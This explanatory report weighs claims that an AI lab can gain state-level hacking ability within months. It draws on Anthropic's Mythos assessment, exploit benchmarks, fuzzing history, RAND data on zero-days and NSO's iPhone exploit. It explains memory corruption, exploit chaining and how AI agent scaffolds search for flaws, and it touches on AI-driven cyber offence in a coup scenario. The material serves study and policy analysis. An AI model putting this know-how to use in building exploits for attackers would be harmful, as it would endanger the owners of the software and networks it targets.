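# How quickly a well-funded AI lab could build systems that find and exploit software flaws on their own

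## Software flaws, exploits and the work of finding them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working program or input that uses such a flaw, for instance to run the attacker's own code on the machine. Criminals use exploits to plant ransomware, intelligence agencies use them to spy, and many software makers pay outside researchers to report flaws before either group finds them. For decades, finding flaws and writing exploits was slow work that only a small number of specialists could do well. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share of it, and in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at this work. Whether another well-funded lab could match that model within months depends a good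 deal on what the work involves and which parts of it suit a machine.

Security researchers sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. An N-day is publicly known, but some machines still run the unfixed version. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of that model, points out that N-days cause a large share of real-world harm and that a published fix shows an attacker where to look.

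### Trusting the input too far

When a photo viewer opens an image file, it reads the picture's width and height from the start of the file, sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size, and copies the pixels in. An ordinary photo never holds more pixels than those dimensions imply, but an attacker can build a file that does. If the viewer doesn't check for this, the extra data overwrites whatever is next in memory. Overwriting data that the program needs for something else is called memory corruption, and often it just crashes the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the code that the program will run next, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can change that address so that opening the picture runs the attacker's code.

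Operating systems and browsers have many places where this can happen, because most of them are written in C and C++, which leave such checks to the programmer. Godefroid noted in *Fuzzing*, a 2020 review article, that Microsoft Windows supported over 360 file formats and needed millions of lines of code just to handle them. The mistakes can be very reasonable. For example, the programmers who wrote CGIF, a small library for GIF images, assumed that compressed data always takes less room than the original, which is almost always true.

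Other flaws, which researchers call logic flaws, don't corrupt memory. If a login page lets a visitor in without a password, every instruction may run exactly as the programmer wrote it, but the code still breaks the security rules. Logic flaws matter later in this report because they don't make the program crash.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

Attacking a well-defended organisation takes several kinds of work, and a person who is excellent at one may be no good at another.

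The work begins with finding a vulnerability, and much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, observe that flaws tend to be outside the obvious security parts of a program, such as the password store. Researchers find them by following outside data through the program into parts that nobody thinks of as dangerous, such as font rendering. Top exploit developers had to learn how font libraries arrange their memory because fonts are complicated and attackers can supply them.

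Exploit development is the work of turning a known flaw into an exploit, which triggers the flaw reliably and produces a result the attacker has chosen. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks this work into a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers. The attacker's input must first reach the faulty code and then trigger the flaw, which usually shows as a crash. The attacker must then turn the crash into a controlled ability to read or write memory inside one isolated part of the program, extend that ability to all of the program's memory, and finally redirect the program to code of the attacker's choosing.

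One exploit is rarely enough against modern software, so attackers combine several, each of which gets past a protection that stops the others. This is called chaining. Browsers, for example, run the code of each web page in a sandbox, a process with few rights, and an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that, because of this, a single serious bug in most cases does not compromise Firefox. Operating systems add their own protections. Linux loads its core at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what he is overwriting until a separate flaw reveals the layout.

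After several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with one type of internal object, Mozilla froze those objects by default. It later saw in its logs that AI models had tried that route many times and failed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect less protection from defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can keep working through the tedious steps.

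The last kind of work is moving through a network after breaking in, because one compromised laptop seldom holds what the attacker wants. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists the usual tasks: mapping the network, scanning it for weaknesses, exploiting them, gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack, step by step.

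Each of these jobs took years to learn, and the Ptaceks argue that the shortage of experts protected everybody else. Experts focused on browsers and phones, where an exploit was worth the most, and largely left hospital systems, routers and printers alone.

### Why exploiting is harder than finding

"Finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable," Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told NPR in April 2026 (KIOS, *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*). By February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 validated, serious flaws in open-source software. But in Anthropic's internal tests, the same model had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own.

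*ExploitBench* tests only exploitation, which is harder than discovery. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Lee and Brumley gave the models the flaw and the code of its fix, so the models did not have to find it. V8 is hard enough to exploit that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, even though all 41 are public. The eight models in the test that were publicly available as of May 2026 routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, managed to run its own code, on a single flaw and only inside OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, did so on 18 of the 41.

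Probability explains part of the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. A search for flaws can succeed even if most attempts fail. If one attempt has a 2% chance of finding some flaw in a large program, then 200 independent attempts have a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Developing an exploit takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. With ten steps and a 90% chance of success at each, the whole series succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a model can retry a failed one. Still, a modest gain in reliability per step can look from outside like a sudden leap in the ability to write exploits.

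Finding a flaw does not always lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, but Anthropic's researchers judged that it would be hard to exploit because it lets an attacker put only a few bytes in the wrong place.

### Fuzzing, and what it misses

Long before language models, researchers automated part of the search for flaws with fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin first demonstrated it systematically in 1988, according to IEEE's *Fuzzing*. He had noticed Unix programs crashing when he sent them commands remotely during a thunderstorm. He and his students then found inputs that crashed over a quarter of the common Unix utilities they examined, according to Fuchsia's *Fuzz testing*, a guide for software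 developers.

Modern fuzzers start from valid files and alter bytes in them. The better ones keep any altered file that reaches new code and build on it. A companion tool such as AddressSanitizer stops the program whenever it touches memory it should not, which exposes corruption that would otherwise go unnoticed. Fuzzing has found thousands of vulnerabilities, and big projects run it continuously.

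Fuzzing is limited because it tests code without any understanding of what the code is for. If a program fails only when a certain 32-bit number in the file has one particular value, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure. Some tools treat such conditions as equations and solve them, but a large program has far too many paths for them to work through. The FFmpeg flaw also depends on a rare condition, a single video frame with more than 65,000 separate slices. Real video has a handful, so every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw. The CGIF flaw is even harder to find. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues note that a fuzzer could execute every line and branch of that library and still miss it, because the failure needs a specific sequence of operations that follows from how GIF compression works.

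Fuzzers also do poorly with near-copies of old mistakes. Willison (2024) quotes Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, as saying that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that software makers had already fixed, and that fuzzing was not catching them. A person catches them by reading the fix and checking where else the programmers made the same mistake. Opus 4.6 did this with GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, after fuzzing and then ordinary code reading had turned up nothing significant. It went through the project's change history, found an old security fix, and searched for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program to prove it.

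### How a language-model agent works

As in that episode, the model reads code, guesses what might go wrong, writes an input to test the guess, runs the program, looks at the result and tries again. It can do this only inside a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks results.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, built an early scaffold of this kind, Naptime, and measured how much it helped on tests in which a model must make a small program misbehave. Meta, which designed the tests, had asked for the answer straight away, with no room for reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. When given a code browser, a debugger and a way to run scripts, the model scored 0.71 in a single attempt and 1.00 when allowed ten. Without the tools, it scored only 0.20 when allowed twenty attempts. The gain therefore came mostly from testing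 and correcting guesses, and only partly from having more tries.

The paper did not overstate its results. Its tests resembled capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a player breaks into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The player knows that the target has a flaw, whereas a researcher examining real software does not know whether there is one to find and has not been told where to start.

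By 2026 Anthropic chose where to look for flaws mostly by brute force, with a little sorting. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. They then set separate copies of the model to work on different files, starting with the highest rated, and had another copy review the reports. How much this search can achieve depends on the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write on one task, and therefore on how much computing someone pays for. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's observation that results kept improving as spending rose in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

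A scaffold can work with different models. Mozilla found it trivial to swap in a newer model once its own system was running. Users can also swap in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove its safeguards.

### Why automatic checking matters so much

Language models make things up, which used to make their reports of security flaws mostly useless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the widely used data-transfer tool curl, told NPR that his team received 185 reports in 2025, many of them evidently AI-written, and that less than 5% described real security problems. Mozilla's early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical.

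Running the code can show whether a reported flaw is real. The model must supply an input that triggers the suspected memory flaw, and AddressSanitizer checks whether that input causes a violation. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. A similar check works for exploits. Lee and Brumley's grading program places a random secret in memory that the attacker should be unable to reach, and passes the exploit only if it returns the secret over several rounds, with memory rearranged each time.

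Few intellectual tasks have results that can be checked as easily and conclusively as an attempted exploit. An essay or a business plan needs someone to judge it, but a machine can test exploits and discard thousands of failures overnight, so people see only the successes. A developer could also train a model directly on these test results, although Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and that these skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

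The verdict is only as reliable as the test behind it, though. Glazunov and Brand found that some of their harder puzzles contained an unintended shortcut, a shallow crash unrelated to the planted flaw. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score on that set fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Logic flaws cause no crash, and Anthropic's team concedes that it loses its near-perfect check for them. Stealth is even harder to score, because an intruder inside a company's network may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a defender was watching.

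## The claim, premise by premise

State-level capability means the ability to find zero-days in hardened software, build reliable exploits for them and run covert operations with the results, as the strongest intelligence agencies do. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, several writers claimed that a private company had gained this ability, or a large part of it, within months. The claim depends on six premises:

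1. State-level capability was scarce because expert labour was scarce.
2. General AI models acquire that expertise as they get better at code and reasoning.
3. Such improvement arrives in steps of months.
4. A lab with enough money can make such a step, or repeat it soon after another lab has.
5. The finished system is cheap to run.
6. Institutions respond in years.

If the first five premises are true, a private lab can gain in months what took states far longer. If the sixth is also true, rules that governments write after the event come too late. Most people who make the argument in public rely on only some of the premises, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

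### Whether experts were the bottleneck

Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. A shortage of experts could explain this, but attackers may also have had no use for most of the rest.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a growing gap between what people know and what they can do. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but hacking of any kind then took skill. Later came "script kiddies", who used attack tools that other people had written and that they barely understood themselves. He sees AI as a much larger step in the same direction. He also worries that attackers who skip the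 long training may be less restrained, because it teaches people a professional code along with the skill.

But other things may have been scarce too. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) calls the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, a high-water mark for hackers outside government. It also says the attackers got in with a password leaked in an unrelated breach and relied on a large criminal operation to get paid. Zero-days would not have helped with either. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found it more capable than its predecessors but unable to attack hardened networks reliably on its own.

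The first premise is fairly safe for exploits but weaker for covert operations. It would be wrong about operations if groups with plenty of exploits still could not stay hidden in a network for months or did not know what to steal.

### Expertise as a by-product

The idea behind the second premise is older than Mythos. In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, described the stages of an intrusion in a public talk. Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser on AI, used those stages in 2019 and 2020 to argue that AI could, at least in theory, help with every one of them. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast interview, he calls that conclusion far more robust after Mythos, and stresses that Mythos is a general-purpose model that wasn't built specifically for hacking. Buchanan is not neutral, since he advises Anthropic, as the podcast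 disclosed, and co-wrote its assessment of the model.

That assessment is also the main evidence for the premise, because outsiders cannot inspect how Anthropic trained Mythos. Carlini and colleagues claim only that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills. Others have stretched this claim, including Goldstein, who writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that the model developed its offensive ability without any direction from Anthropic's engineers. But a model trained on much of what people have published about hacking starts with knowledge of the subject. This concern is partly why Carlini and colleagues moved to testing on zero-days. On known flaws, they could not easily tell new ability from a remembered solution.

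It would count against the premise if a model got much better at ordinary programming but no better at exploits, or if a lab turned out to have trained for exploits all along. Either would be good news for governments, because a lab would then need a dedicated hacking programme, which inspectors could look for. If the premise is true, any lab that builds a very good programming model also gets a hacking model. Schneier doubts that a developer could remove the skill. He argues that nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without teaching them about poisons, and that a model that can find and fix flaws likewise has the knowledge to attack them.

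Users may still need some expertise of their own. People with no security training asked Mythos for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning, but they were engineers at Anthropic. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's head of security, says in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that organisations need enough computing power and a rigorous scaffold to get the most from the model. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, expects specialist knowledge to remain valuable in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems, where Mythos "may succeed for whoever brings the expertise". If so, Mythos would reduce the shortage of experts in those fields but not eliminate it.

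### Steps of months, and who can take them

Governments have endorsed the third premise, at least in words. In mid-2026 the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

Some specialists who played down the April announcement said that progress had been gradual. One researcher with early access to Mythos told Insurance Journal that AI had been finding more bugs than their team could handle "for months if not years". Schneier and Barath Raghavan similarly see Mythos as the first of a series of incremental steps (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Buchanan himself suspects that people will look back on Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos, as the real turning point. None of this contradicts the premise, because small steps every few months can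 add up as quickly as one big jump. Several releases in a row with no gain on the same test would contradict it.

Premise 4 covers both building such a model first and copying one that already exists, which are quite different achievements. The public statements are mostly about copying. Krishnan cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models, foreign programmes and others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and he thinks even that is optimistic. Goldstein writes that leading companies typically replicate each other's capabilities within months, and that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with American models within months, partly through distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

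By May, Schneier thought others had already caught up. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, was comparable to Mythos. It also cites a company called Aisle, which reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The Aisle result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a team reproducing a published finding already knows there is a flaw to find.

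Buchanan is more cautious about how fast this can go. He says Mythos by all accounts needed a huge amount of computing power, so export controls on chips should limit who can follow for a while, though he does not know how long. He has long supported such controls. The premise would fail if several rich labs tried for years and stayed well behind. It would be half true if rich labs could copy such a system quickly but only a company with years of work behind it could build the first one.

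### What "cheap" covers

Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The runs cost under $20,000 in total, less than a specialist on $240,000 a year earns in a month. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but, as they point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

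The low figure covers a search for flaws, and the best flaw the search found can crash a machine but does not give an attacker control of it. The figure also seems to leave out the cost of the people who work with the model. Anthropic pays professional contractors to check bug reports by hand before it sends them to software makers. An attacker could skip that check but would need to pay for other things, such as servers to attack from and people who know the target.

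Schneier, however, calls Mythos "very expensive to run" and suspects that Anthropic lacked the resources to release it to everyone. He and Carlini and colleagues can both be right, because a model can cost a lot per word and still find flaws for less than a specialist would charge. The premise would fail if producing a usable exploit, including failed runs and human checking, cost nearly as much as hiring a specialist.

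A lab could gain the capability even if each run were very expensive, but the running cost determines how much the lab can do with it and who else can afford to use it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper that the research group Forethought published in April 2025, a year before Mythos, considered an extreme case. It estimated that by 2030 one AI project might be able to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which is equivalent to the labour of 5 to 50 billion workers. Such a project could put orders of magnitude more labour into cyber offence than the whole world does today. The estimate assumes systems as efficient as the human brain, and the paper is about AI that surpasses top human experts, far beyond anything that existed in 2025. The reasoning also applies at smaller scales, because a state has to recruit and train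 each new expert, whereas a lab trains a model once and then pays only to run more copies.

### How slow institutions are

Steve Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that intelligence agencies and companies will be limited by how fast they can change what they actually use, not by budgets, legal authority or access to models. He says the side that adopts AI faster gains an advantage that doubles every four months, so a response that would be good enough today will be 8 times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two.

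His arithmetic is right, since doubling every four months gives three doublings in one year and six in two. But he applies a growth rate for AI to the gap between attackers and defenders. That gap would grow that fast only if attackers turned every gain in AI into better attacks while defenders didn't improve, and defenders can use the same models.

Krishnan supports the premise better. He writes that Congress has failed for two decades to make the owners of critical infrastructure share information about threats, and that in April 2026 officials were still finalising the reporting rules that a 2022 law required. Schneier similarly observes that most of the advice in the Five Eyes statement was already familiar at the Senate hearing in 1998.

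Krishnan also gives the best counterexample. The US aviation regulator can ground a whole fleet of aircraft immediately, without the usual consultation, because Congress gave it that power in advance. So even if premise 6 is true of new laws, governments can still act quickly if they have the necessary powers before the event. Their first reactions can also be quick. By early May, about a month after the announcement, the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Considering rules is far from enforcing them, but a binding rule within a few months would be strong evidence against the premise.

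### Three meanings of "within months"

A period of months needs a starting point, and the choice changes the claim a great deal.

The time could be measured from a lab's founding. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had raised billions of dollars by the time it announced Mythos, so on this reading the capability took about five years. A lab that started today could use published methods and open-weight models, and might well be faster. But Mythos is not evidence that a new company could do it in months, and none of the writers here claims that one could, though phrases like "a private lab can now do this in months" may give readers that idea.

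The measurement could instead start with the previous model at a lab already at the frontier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. Carlini and colleagues make this comparison when they write that the new abilities "emerged very quickly", and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report, does too when it describes Opus 4.6 as two months old. Buchanan's argument also depends on this starting point, as does Goldstein's before he turns to how fast rivals copy.

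However, the 61 days are the time between two announcements, so they show how little warning everyone else had but are a poor guide to how long the work took. Carlini and colleagues had already been testing Mythos for about a month by 7 April, so a working version existed roughly a month after Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic had very probably started building it before Opus 4.6 was released.

A third way to measure the time is to start when a developer already has a good general model and wants a system that hacks. For Anthropic, this step took almost no time. Carlini and colleagues reused the simple scaffold from their earlier work, with an instruction about a paragraph long. Before Mythos, this was the most natural reading of the argument. In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI could "turn rare expertise into commodity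 capabilities". One of their examples was Villager, a tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole attack chains. Such a tool is limited by what its model can do, but anyone who builds one can skip training the model, which is the most expensive part, so this reading doesn't require a well-funded lab.

Heather Adkins, one of the essay's three authors, is a security executive at Google, and the essay's evidence includes Google's bug-finding system. But the authors expected the most skilled humans to keep an edge for now, and they called their forecasts speculation.

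Blank and Krishnan's arguments also depend on almost anyone being able to use such a model soon after the first one appears, and none of these readings establishes that. Blank expects script kiddies to have state-level tools "within a few months", and certainly within a year. Krishnan writes that state hacking tools used to spread in stages: a state developed them, somebody stole or leaked them, rivals copied them, and finally criminals used them. That took years or decades, and he writes that Mythos compresses it into one release cycle. He published this nine days after the announcement, when only the first stage had clearly happened and Anthropic was sharing the model with about fifty companies. Something like the second stage followed within weeks, when at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. But an intruder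 who uses a model on its owner's computers gets no copy of it, and the owner can cut off access.

Blank also misinterprets the age of the flaws Mythos found. He writes that a number of them were really "nation-state exploits built over decades", but Anthropic's assessment describes ordinary programming mistakes that nobody had noticed. A flaw's age shows how long people overlooked it, not how long anyone worked on it or whether any state knew about it, so a machine that finds a 27-year-old flaw overnight hasn't done 27 years of work.

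### What the ability is worth

Krishnan compares Mythos to the atomic bomb because he thinks it gives nearly anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. He is an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve and a fellow at Harvard, where he studies AI-enabled hacking. Buchanan, who has a closer connection to Anthropic, concludes more modestly that a government with such a tool would mostly want to use it quietly, to spy and to position itself inside other people's networks, because boasting about it would send everyone looking for the flaws. He and his fellow guest Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, agree that Mythos changes how the sides play but that it is "still the same game".

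Several of the warnings come from people with something to gain. Goldstein advises an investment firm that specialises in cybersecurity, and he quotes one of its partners on how unprepared the world's defences are. Schneier suggests that withholding Mythos was good for Anthropic's valuation, since the company could hint at abilities without proving them. The people who call the fears overblown have interests too. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, grants that Mythos is "a real technical advance" but thinks the public response goes beyond the evidence.

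The sceptics have some evidence from actual attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official who now works at the security company Halcyon, told Insurance Journal that most threats still don't rely on AI, and that some ransomware attacks already take less than an hour. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* finds that Russian and Chinese spies have used generative AI only to refine what they could already do. One Russian group built a language model into its malware, but the security firm CrowdStrike judged that this didn't make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. Such evidence reflects what attackers had started using more than what the newest models could do.

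James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the think tank CEPA, gives the flattest rejection. He calls it "sloppy thinking" to equate AI with nuclear weapons, and he attributes part of the alarm to a publicity campaign for regulation that would suit the big AI companies. He thinks the leading cyber powers have probably had similar capabilities for years, at greater cost, and already succeed so often that better tools will add little. He considers Russian-speaking ransomware gangs good enough already too. Lewis thinks the main beneficiaries will be the weaker states and criminals who could not afford such skills before, and he expects a surge in crime that is expensive but survivable.

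Lewis offers no evidence about what the agencies can do, and most such evidence would be secret. He also accepts much of the claim. He sees Mythos as a case of machines replacing labour, which is close to the first two premises, and he says that it lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, which is the fifth. He disputes how much harm will follow. He lists the leading powers as Russia, China, the United States, Britain, Israel and "a few others". If he is right about what they can do, then in April 2026 a five-year-old company could find and exploit flaws about as well as they could, and probably for less money.

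## How long the capability took before 2026: states, companies and automatic tools

Testing the claim that a lab can now do in months what took states decades requires knowing how fast skilled people worked without AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has the best records. It covers 207 zero-day exploits that one private group, called BUSBY in the study to protect its identity, accumulated between 2002 and 2016. The study treats the collection as a stand-in for what a capable state would hold, because some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments and governments used many of its products. The data leave out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to include, and those may well have been the best ones.

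### One exploit, a few weeks

Half of BUSBY's exploits took 22 days or less to develop, measured from when a researcher judged a flaw worth exploiting to when the exploit worked reliably enough to hand to a client. Almost a third took a week or less, 71% took at most a month, and only 10% took more than 90 days. The two slowest took more than two years because they were unreliable, and one of them kept working in the lab but failing outside it.

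These times leave out the search for the flaw, which BUSBY had not recorded, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals in the business how long it took. One company said its searches took about a month on average and very rarely more than two, and another estimated two to three weeks. Adding a month of searching to 22 days of development gives about seven and a half weeks per exploit. At a salary of $150,000 a year, plus 40% for the employer's overheads, that labour costs about $30,000.

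That figure counts only the successes, as Ablon and Bogart acknowledge. Researchers often looked at a product for a week to a month, found nothing useful, and put it aside or passed it to a colleague. One team in the study said that each of its researchers delivered about four fully working exploits a year, or one every 13 weeks, which at the same salary comes to about $52,500 per exploit. That team may have had harder targets than BUSBY, but about three months is probably a fairer estimate than three weeks for the expert time each exploit took.

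The experts' output also varied widely. Of the 21 BUSBY developers whose output the study charts, three wrote 92 of the 204 exploits, or 45%, and six wrote one each. Those who wrote more than one stayed productive at the group for about four and a half years on average. An agency that wanted twice as many exploits could not simply hire twice as many people, because a few exceptional researchers wrote many of the exploits and most of them would be gone within a few years. This is good evidence that expert labour was scarce.

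Agencies could still build up a stock of exploits, because zero-days lasted a long time. Ablon and Bogart estimate that 6.9 years passed on average before an outsider found and published the flaw behind an exploit. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They also report that outsiders found about 6% of the stock in a typical year. That is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years, which implies a loss of about 13% a year. The 6% figure is a median over successive one-year periods and covers a wider set of exploits, so it's best to treat both figures as rough.

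Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the study, points out that the data are few and may be unusual. (The VEP is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it has found.) The data also show how often flaws became public, but an agency would most like to know how often a rival agency had secretly found the same flaw.

### Why a cyber force took longer

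In *No Shortcuts*, a 2022 book about why states struggle to build military cyber forces, the political scientist Max Smeets lists exploits as one of five things such a force needs, alongside people, toolsets, infrastructure and an organisational structure. According to Nakayama's (2023) review, also titled *No shortcuts*, Smeets argues that many countries claim to have a military cyber branch but only a few, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively engage in cyber operations. American University's *Book Review* adds that he drew partly on interviews with officials and focused on "cyber effect operations", which are meant to disrupt or damage something.

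James Lewis, who also thinks the leading powers had abilities like those of Mythos for years, disputes this in *Is There a Cyber Arms Race?* (2024). He counts at least a dozen countries with competent cyber forces, now mostly used for intelligence. He and Smeets disagree less than it seems, because a country can be good at stealing email without being able to shut down a power station at a chosen time. Even a dozen is a small share of the world's nearly 200 states, most of which could easily afford a few developers at $150,000 a year, so something other than the cost of exploits must have held the rest back.

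Building this capability also involves upkeep. RAND estimated that a military cyber weapons programme would spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working. With exactly five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, at least a hundred times the labour cost of a typical BUSBY exploit. RAND attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how long vulnerabilities last and how complex the weapons are. The targets also keep changing. Mobile phones received a minor software update every 20 days on average and industrial control systems every 178 days, and any update can remove the flaw or move something the exploit relies on.

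An exploit that works in a lab may also fail on a real target. Ablon and Bogart describe teams that list every version and configuration of a program and test their exploit about 1,000 times on each. Even that may not be enough, because a busy machine, or one set up in another language, can arrange its memory in ways the lab didn't reproduce. Ablon and Bogart add that success often depends on the operator's experience, such as knowing to wait until the office is empty and the network is quiet.

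Exploits can be a small part of an operation, as they were for Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and became public in 2010. It used four zero-days in Microsoft's software. At BUSBY's median speed, one developer would need 88 days to write four exploits. But Stuxnet's developers also had to learn how the Iranian plant controlled its centrifuges, write code that would damage them without alerting the engineers, and get it into a site that was cut off from the internet. A machine that could only find and exploit flaws would have helped much less with these tasks than with the exploits.

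### A company that had already caught up

In 2021 the Israeli company NSO Group showed that a private firm could at least write exploits as well as almost any state, without AI. Citizen Lab (2021), a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, found an exploit, which it named FORCEDENTRY, while examining a Saudi activist's phone. The exploit installed NSO's Pegasus spyware through Apple's iMessage without the phone's owner clicking on anything. Citizen Lab believes that NSO had used it since at least February 2021. Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September, so the exploit had probably worked on the latest iPhones for seven months or more.

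Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, analysed the exploit and ranked it among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. They concluded that NSO's abilities rivalled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states". The part of the phone under attack had no scripting language, so NSO's engineers built a small simulated computer out of more than 70,000 commands in an old format for scanned documents, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

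So a private company already had exploits of this quality before 2026. NSO was about 11 years old when Citizen Lab found FORCEDENTRY, and its exploits had been improving for some time. In a 2016 case, its customers still had to persuade the target to tap a link in a text message.

NSO was a private company, but Beer and Groß describe its business as selling packaged hacking to governments that have no such ability of their own, so state budgets paid for the work. The expertise stayed with NSO's engineers, and a government that bought Pegasus could use it but could not make the next one. Anyone with access to a model that writes exploits, by contrast, can use it to produce new ones.

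Governments without an NSO contract could buy exploits from brokers. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart put most sales to governments at $50,000 to $100,000, with some as high as $300,000, and noted that even complete iPhone exploits rarely reached $1 million. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit that needed no click and survived a restart, and $2 million for a similar iPhone exploit, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU's institutions. By 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, was offering up to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $9 million for exploits that worked through a text message alone, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*. 9to5Mac reports that such brokers say they resell to government agencies and their contractors.

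These are maximum offers on price lists that also serve as advertising. Ablon and Bogart heard that brokers and developers often exaggerate their prices to people who might publish them. Still, the top advertised price for an iPhone exploit rose from $2 million to $7 million in five years. Apple's and Google's defences are one likely reason, since attackers have to chain more flaws together to break into harder targets. CERT-EU suspected a similar cause when Android exploits first became more expensive than iPhone ones.

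The popular claim that the capability took decades to build therefore has little support. A good developer needed weeks to write an exploit, or a few months if failed attempts are counted, and a customer with a few million dollars could buy one instead. Building an organisation that could produce exploits regularly and use them without getting caught did take years. An AI lab that automates exploit development saves weeks of work on each exploit, which is valuable, but it has not yet avoided the years needed to build such an organisation.

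### Machines against machines

In 2017 Ablon and Bogart wrote that nobody would find or exploit vulnerabilities "without humans in the loop". In a footnote they mention an attempt by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to do this without people, but add that people still had to program the machines.

That attempt was the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final was held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems competed for several hours with no human help. Each had to find flaws in the programs they were all running, write exploits that proved the flaws, and repair its own copies before the others attacked them. The company ForAllSecure won $2 million with its system, Mayhem, which combined fuzzing with tools that treat the conditions in a program as equations to solve.

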